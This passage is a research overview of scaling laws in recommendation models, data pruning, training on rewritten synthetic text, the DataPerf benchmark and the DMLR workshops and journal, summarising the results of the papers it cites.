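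Adding layers lowered the loss more when the inputs were richer, which supports the 2022 proposal to record more features per example. Going from one layer to four lowered the loss by 0.07 percentage points when the inputs identified items only by ID, and by 0.118 points when they also described the items' content.

Longer user histories also helped, and in the ranking model they gave the steepest gains. But they require the company to log and store more of each user's past, so retention is again a problem. An engineering post by Meta (2026) describes keeping user logs in one central store and joining them to the training data when needed. Avoiding duplicate copies reduces the storage that long histories need, but it does not remove a limit on how long the company can keep them. The post also describes an optimised version of Wukong, so the 2024 design has remained in use.

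The rates of improvement in these studies vary widely.

| Work | Fall in loss for ten times the computation |
|---|---|
| Ardalani and colleagues, DLRM | about 0.5% beyond the best run, then less |
| Zhai and colleagues, generative ranking model | about 2.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Wukong | about 0.17% |
| Xiong and colleagues, large user model | 0.10 to 0.12% |
| Xiong and colleagues, ranking model | 0.13 to 0.27% |

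The figures can't be used to rank the designs, because they come from different datasets and baselines and the teams counted computation differently. They show that a model can keep improving, but slowly. The newer formulas have no floor, so they can't be used to estimate where the gains will end.

### A test on public data

*Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (Chen, Su and colleagues, November 2026), from Meta and the National University of Singapore, is easier for outsiders to check because it uses public data, including 4.2 billion advertising examples from Criteo and 20 million film ratings. The researchers made more than 40 changes to Wukong, to the network behind the generative recommenders and to language models that recommend films. A "feature" in the title can be any such change, from a new optimiser to an extra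 input. The loss followed a power law with no constant term after nearly all the changes, including harmful ones, and R² was at least 0.97 in the fits they list.

The researchers used these curves to decide which changes were worth a full training run. Five runs at 10% to 50% of full scale used about 55% as much compute as one full run, and the fitted curve predicted the full-scale loss with a margin of error. The method correctly separated changes that lowered the loss by more than 1% from those that did not. A single small run could be misleading, since adding film genres to the input made a Llama language model worse at small scale but better at full scale. The power law failed for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters when the researchers added genres, perhaps because the model was too small to use the longer input.

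These fits do not refute the floor in the 2022 study. The new experiments cover only a tenfold range of data, and over that range a curve still far above its floor looks much like a curve with no floor. The largest Wukong model also had embeddings 64 numbers wide, the width at which Ardalani and her co-authors had seen returns begin to diminish. Chen and colleagues shrank the data and the model together in their Wukong and film-rating experiments, so one cannot tell from those fits whether a team with a larger budget should spend it on data or parameters.

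## Experiments and competitions on the quality of training data

In 2017 the Baidu team suspected that a steeper learning curve might require a change in the data. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) showed that, at least in theory, pruning can produce such a curve. Pruning means discarding part of a training set and training on the rest. If it removes the right examples, error can fall faster than any power law.

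Their theory concerns the perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a straight boundary. Examples are harder the closer they are to the boundary. If a team always keeps the same share of a growing dataset, such as the hardest fifth, error drops quickly at first but then returns to a power law with the same exponent as for unselected data. To sustain the faster decline, the team must keep a smaller share as the dataset grows and rank the examples almost perfectly. If the ranking relies on a boundary tilted 10 degrees from the true one, then on large datasets the team gains nothing by keeping less than 24% of the data. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%. It is better to keep the easy examples when data is scarce and the hard ones when it is plentiful.

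In experiments on three image collections, ResNets improved faster than a power law over the range tested. The researchers could discard 20% of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, without losing accuracy. But their curves count only the examples that remain after pruning, so the method reduces training time but not the cost of collecting data. Most existing ways of ranking examples also did badly on ImageNet, even those that had worked on smaller collections. The faster improvement depends on keeping 30% of the data or less, and Ayed and Hayou (2023) argue in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* that methods of this kind, which score each example and keep the top scorers, generally fail at that level.

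### Data quality and training speed

Ari Morcos, a senior author of the 2022 paper, worked at Meta and later wrote two papers with Ardalani on pruning. In her own work on data quality, Ardalani first looked at how it affects training speed. In an invited talk, Ardalani (2022) argued that engineers who already design hardware and software together should design the data along with both.

In their 2023 workshop poster, *On Data Quality and Speed of Training*, Ardalani, Elhoushi and Wu measured data quality along four dimensions: label correctness, information density, coverage of possible inputs and resolution of the input space. They tested six model designs on images and text and reported that poor data can slow training by a factor of 10 to 100. The factor depends on how bad the data is, so a team cannot use it to estimate what it would gain by cleaning an ordinary dataset.

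### Pruning code and image captions

In *Decoding Data Quality via Synthetic Corruptions* (2023), Yang, Singh and colleagues, with Ardalani as the last of ten authors, looked for an efficient way to find bad code in a large collection. They used a pretrained model to embed each file, placing similar files close together, and grouped the files into clusters. Then they deliberately damaged files, for example by deleting closing brackets or reversing the conditions in "if" statements. Damaged files tended to move into smaller clusters and away from the cluster centres, especially when the damage broke the syntax. The researchers therefore treated files they had not altered as suspect if they were in similar positions.

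To test this, they removed 20% of the 12.6 million Python files in the Stack, a public collection of code, and used the rest to continue training an existing language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained every version for the same number of steps. The scores show the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt in two sets of short programming tasks.

| Files removed | HumanEval | MBPP |
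|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 33.4% |
| 20% at random | 24.0% | 31.9% |
| 20% from small clusters | 23.2% | 35.0% |
| 20% far from cluster centres | 26.8% | 30.8% |
| 20% by both rules | 28.0% | 33.0% |

HumanEval has 164 problems, so the gain of three percentage points means five more solved problems. Each rule alone helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other. The team also tried several ways of balancing the two rules and reported the one that performed best, which tends to overstate the improvement. The pruned models reached the unpruned model's score in fewer steps, but these experiments do not show how the benefit changes as the dataset grows, so they do not establish whether pruning changes the slope of the learning curve.

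*Sieve* (Mahmoud, Elhoushi and colleagues, 2023), which Ardalani also co-authored, applies pruning to pairs of images and captions from the web. CLIP models learn to match pictures with text from such pairs, but many of the captions have little to do with the picture. The usual filter, CLIPScore, uses an existing CLIP model to rate how well each caption matches its image. That model learned from the same kind of noisy pairs, so it repeats their mistakes. For instance, it gave a high score to a photograph of a living room with a caption about the best places to stay in a New Zealand town.

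Sieve scores each image-caption pair by comparing the original caption with several captions written by a model trained on 14 million cleaner pairs. A small language model makes the comparison, and the closest match sets the score. The researchers tested Sieve on DataComp, a benchmark in which entrants filter a fixed pool of image-caption pairs, train a CLIP model on the remaining pairs using a standard recipe, and evaluate it on 38 tasks. They averaged the Sieve score with CLIPScore and kept the top 20% of pairs. Compared with CLIPScore alone, this raised the average result by 2.6 percentage points on a pool of 128 million pairs and by 1.7 points on a pool of 1.28 billion. On tasks that involve finding the right image or caption, the gain was 2.7 points on the smaller pool and 4.5 on the larger one. The tests on the larger pool also used a larger model and more training, so the two results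 do not isolate the effect of data size.

### Training on rewritten text

A language model can rewrite poor text that would otherwise be discarded. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models to find out when such synthetic data helps. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The natural text came unfiltered from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral rewrote some pages in clear, encyclopaedia-like prose and others as questions and answers. It also wrote new textbook chapters on topics drawn from the web text.

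| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | No faster |
| One-third rewritten pages, two-thirds web text | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster at large data budgets |
| Textbooks only | Notably higher loss |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web text | Higher loss |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web text | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |

In a finer search, the best share of clear-prose rewrites was about 30% across the sizes tested. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. A stronger rewriter did not always help. Text from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was better than text from one with 3 billion, but text from a 70-billion-parameter version was no better than the 8-billion model's for questions and answers, and worse for clear prose. That comparison used only one size of trained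 model and 5 billion tokens, so the result may not hold for longer training.

A lower irreducible loss can make a mixture's speed-up grow with the data budget, even if its learning curve has the same exponent. Suppose two mixtures have the same coefficient and an exponent of −0.3, but the better one has an irreducible loss 0.1 lower. When the worse mixture's reducible loss is 0.4, the better mixture can match its total loss with a reducible loss of 0.5, which takes about half the data. When the worse mixture's reducible loss has fallen to 0.1, the better mixture needs a reducible loss of only 0.2, which takes about a tenth of the data, so the speed-up has grown from about 2 to about 10. Kang and colleagues estimated a lower irreducible loss for every mixture of web and synthetic text than for web text alone, with the lowest for one-third clear prose. These estimates are extrapolations, but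 they explain the speed-up more simply than a better exponent does.

Using unfiltered web text as the baseline probably enlarges the gain, since an ordinary quality filter might have achieved part of it. The team measured only loss, not performance on tasks, and used English text without code or mathematics. Larger models may benefit less from rewritten text. With more data, a mixture with two-thirds rewritten text did slightly better than one with a third, but with larger models it did slightly worse.

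The results also bear on model collapse, the predicted decline of models that train on the output of other models. Some theorists had argued that even 1% of synthetic data can do harm. Kang and colleagues saw no decline in models trained on rewritten pages, although the results with textbook-style data resembled the prediction. They tested a single round of training, whereas the worst forecasts concern many rounds, in which each model trains on the output of the previous one.

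Two papers from 2026 disagree about what happens at larger scale. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) found that paraphrased text helps less as models and datasets grow. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and extrapolated that paraphrasing stops helping at about 7 billion. Their formula values a paraphrased token at no more than one fresh token, so it cannot account for the 2025 result, in which a mixture with rewritten text beat the same amount of natural text. They paraphrased Dolma-3, a curated training collection that leaves a rewriter less to clean up than raw web pages do.

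In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting still helped with a 22-billion-parameter model. Even though they counted the computation spent on rewriting as part of the budget, the best share of rewritten text for general web text rose from under 10% in their smallest runs to 32% in their largest, close to the 30% that Kang and colleagues had found. For code and mathematics, the best share reached 100%.

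In the large run, using 32% rewritten text lowered the average loss from 1.061 to 0.983 bits per byte. The loss fell most on code, which the natural data covered poorly and the rewriting model handled well, and did not fall on C4, a standard collection of ordinary English web pages. Some of the benefit therefore comes from knowledge that the rewriting model adds, which may explain part of the disagreement with Qin and colleagues.

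Roberts and colleagues assumed that the share of rewritten data affects only the irreducible term, and gave all mixtures the same exponents. Their formula predicted the loss of the large run to within 1.1%, although that run used 33 times as much computation as any run used to fit it. A lower irreducible term with unchanged exponents therefore describes their measurements well. Of the work covered here, only the 2022 pruning experiments are claimed to have changed the shape of the scaling curve.

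### How DataPerf scores datasets

These experiments are hard to compare because each team chose its own models and tests. DataPerf freezes the model, the training settings and the metric, so any difference in score comes from the data. Mazumder and colleagues trace the benchmark to a pilot contest on images of Roman numerals. Entrants could clean, extend or rearrange a training set, but not change the model. They raised its accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, compared with 90.2% for people. Automatic selection and augmentation did best, although the organisers had expected correcting wrong labels to win. Training a network for each of the 2,500 submissions was expensive, so the organisers looked for cheaper designs for later tasks.

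In the speech task, entrants pick at most 25 or 60 clips from a large, noisy collection to train a detector for five spoken words. They do this in English, Portuguese and Indonesian. The score is F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of target words the model finds; a perfect score is 1. In English, a method that discards suspicious clips scored 0.49 with 25 clips, while a method that tries out different subsets scored 0.41 with 60, so better selection more than made up for having fewer than half as many clips. In Indonesian, however, the two methods' scores differed by only 0.01.

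The image task is similar. Entrants choose training images for recognising cupcakes, hawks and sushi. The three baseline methods scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

The label-debugging task simulates the situation of a team that can't check every label. Entrants rank the training images by how much harm they expect a wrong label to do. The server corrects labels in that order and retrains the classifier until it reaches 95% of the accuracy it would have with fully corrected data. Reaching that target took corrections to 51.75% of the examples in random order, and 15.54% in the order chosen by DataScope, an existing tool. DataScope approximates the Shapley value, which is an example's average contribution to accuracy across all possible subsets of the training data. It uses an approximation because an exact calculation would have to consider 2^N subsets for N examples.

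In the data-buying task, entrants divide a budget among sellers after seeing prices, summary statistics and five samples from each seller. In all five simulated markets, buying evenly from all sellers beat both baselines that spent everything on one seller. The final classifier scored between 0.005 and 0.063 higher than it did with the better baseline. A fifth task, Adversarial Nibbler, collects cases in which text-to-image models produce unsafe images, to help developers find gaps in their safeguards.

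Mazumder and colleagues report baseline scores for the four data tasks but no contest results. They say the leaderboards are permanent and that MLCommons keeps them open to new entries after each contest ends.

These tasks may reveal little about training large models. The speech task trains simple classifiers on features that a pretrained network has already extracted, and the debugging task does much the same with images, so most of the learning happens before the entrant's data is used. This setup lets people without GPUs take part, and small classifiers of this kind are common in real products, such as the wake-word detectors in phones. But a method that wins with 25 clips could be the wrong one for billions of examples. According to the perceptron theory, it is best to keep easy examples when data is scarce and hard ones when it is plentiful.

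DataComp is better evidence than DataPerf for large-scale training because entrants filter up to 1.28 billion pairs in the version that Mahmoud and colleagues used, and each entry involves training a whole CLIP model. Its successor, DataComp-LM, applies the same design to text, with language models of up to 7 billion parameters. DataPerf still tests label correction under a budget and buying data, which neither of the other two covers.

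Both designs allow entrants to tailor data to the test. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that most of one rival method's gain on DataComp came from selecting data that resembled the evaluation tasks. In DataPerf's buying task, entrants can see the evaluation data. The DataPerf organisers planned a partial remedy, a "closed division" in which entrants would submit an algorithm and the server would run it on training data the entrants had not seen.

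### The DMLR workshops and journal

DataPerf developed alongside a series of workshops on data-centric machine learning that began at NeurIPS in 2021. The series moved to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2022, and in 2024 it also had an edition at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

| Year and conference | Workshop | Ardalani listed as organiser |
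|---|---|---|
| 2022, ICML | DataPerf | Yes |
| 2023, ICML | Data-centric Machine Learning Research (DMLR) | Yes |
| 2024, ICLR | DMLR: Harnessing Momentum for Science | No |
| 2024, ICML | DMLR: Datasets for Foundation Models | No |

The 2023 workshop covered data tools and governance as well as datasets and benchmarks. ICLR's *Data-centric Machine Learning Research (DMLR)* workshop focused on scientific uses, and the DMLR community also invited work on data-centric approaches to AI alignment on its site. ICML's workshop of the same name focused on the datasets behind large general-purpose models. Its posters included Ayed and Hayou's critique of pruning. Five of Ardalani's co-authors on the code-pruning paper also presented a simpler approach there, removing long files.

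The same community founded a journal, also called DMLR, as a sister publication to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The founding announcement lists Ardalani as one of five editors-in-chief, with Isabelle Guyon, Neil Lawrence, Joaquin Vanschoren and Ce Zhang. The founders noted that the main outlet for such work, the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS, opened once a year and had accepted only 36.46% of papers in 2022, so rejected authors often waited another year. They also wanted to publish longer papers and to cover more than finished datasets, including methods for collecting, cleaning and valuing data and audits of datasets already in use.
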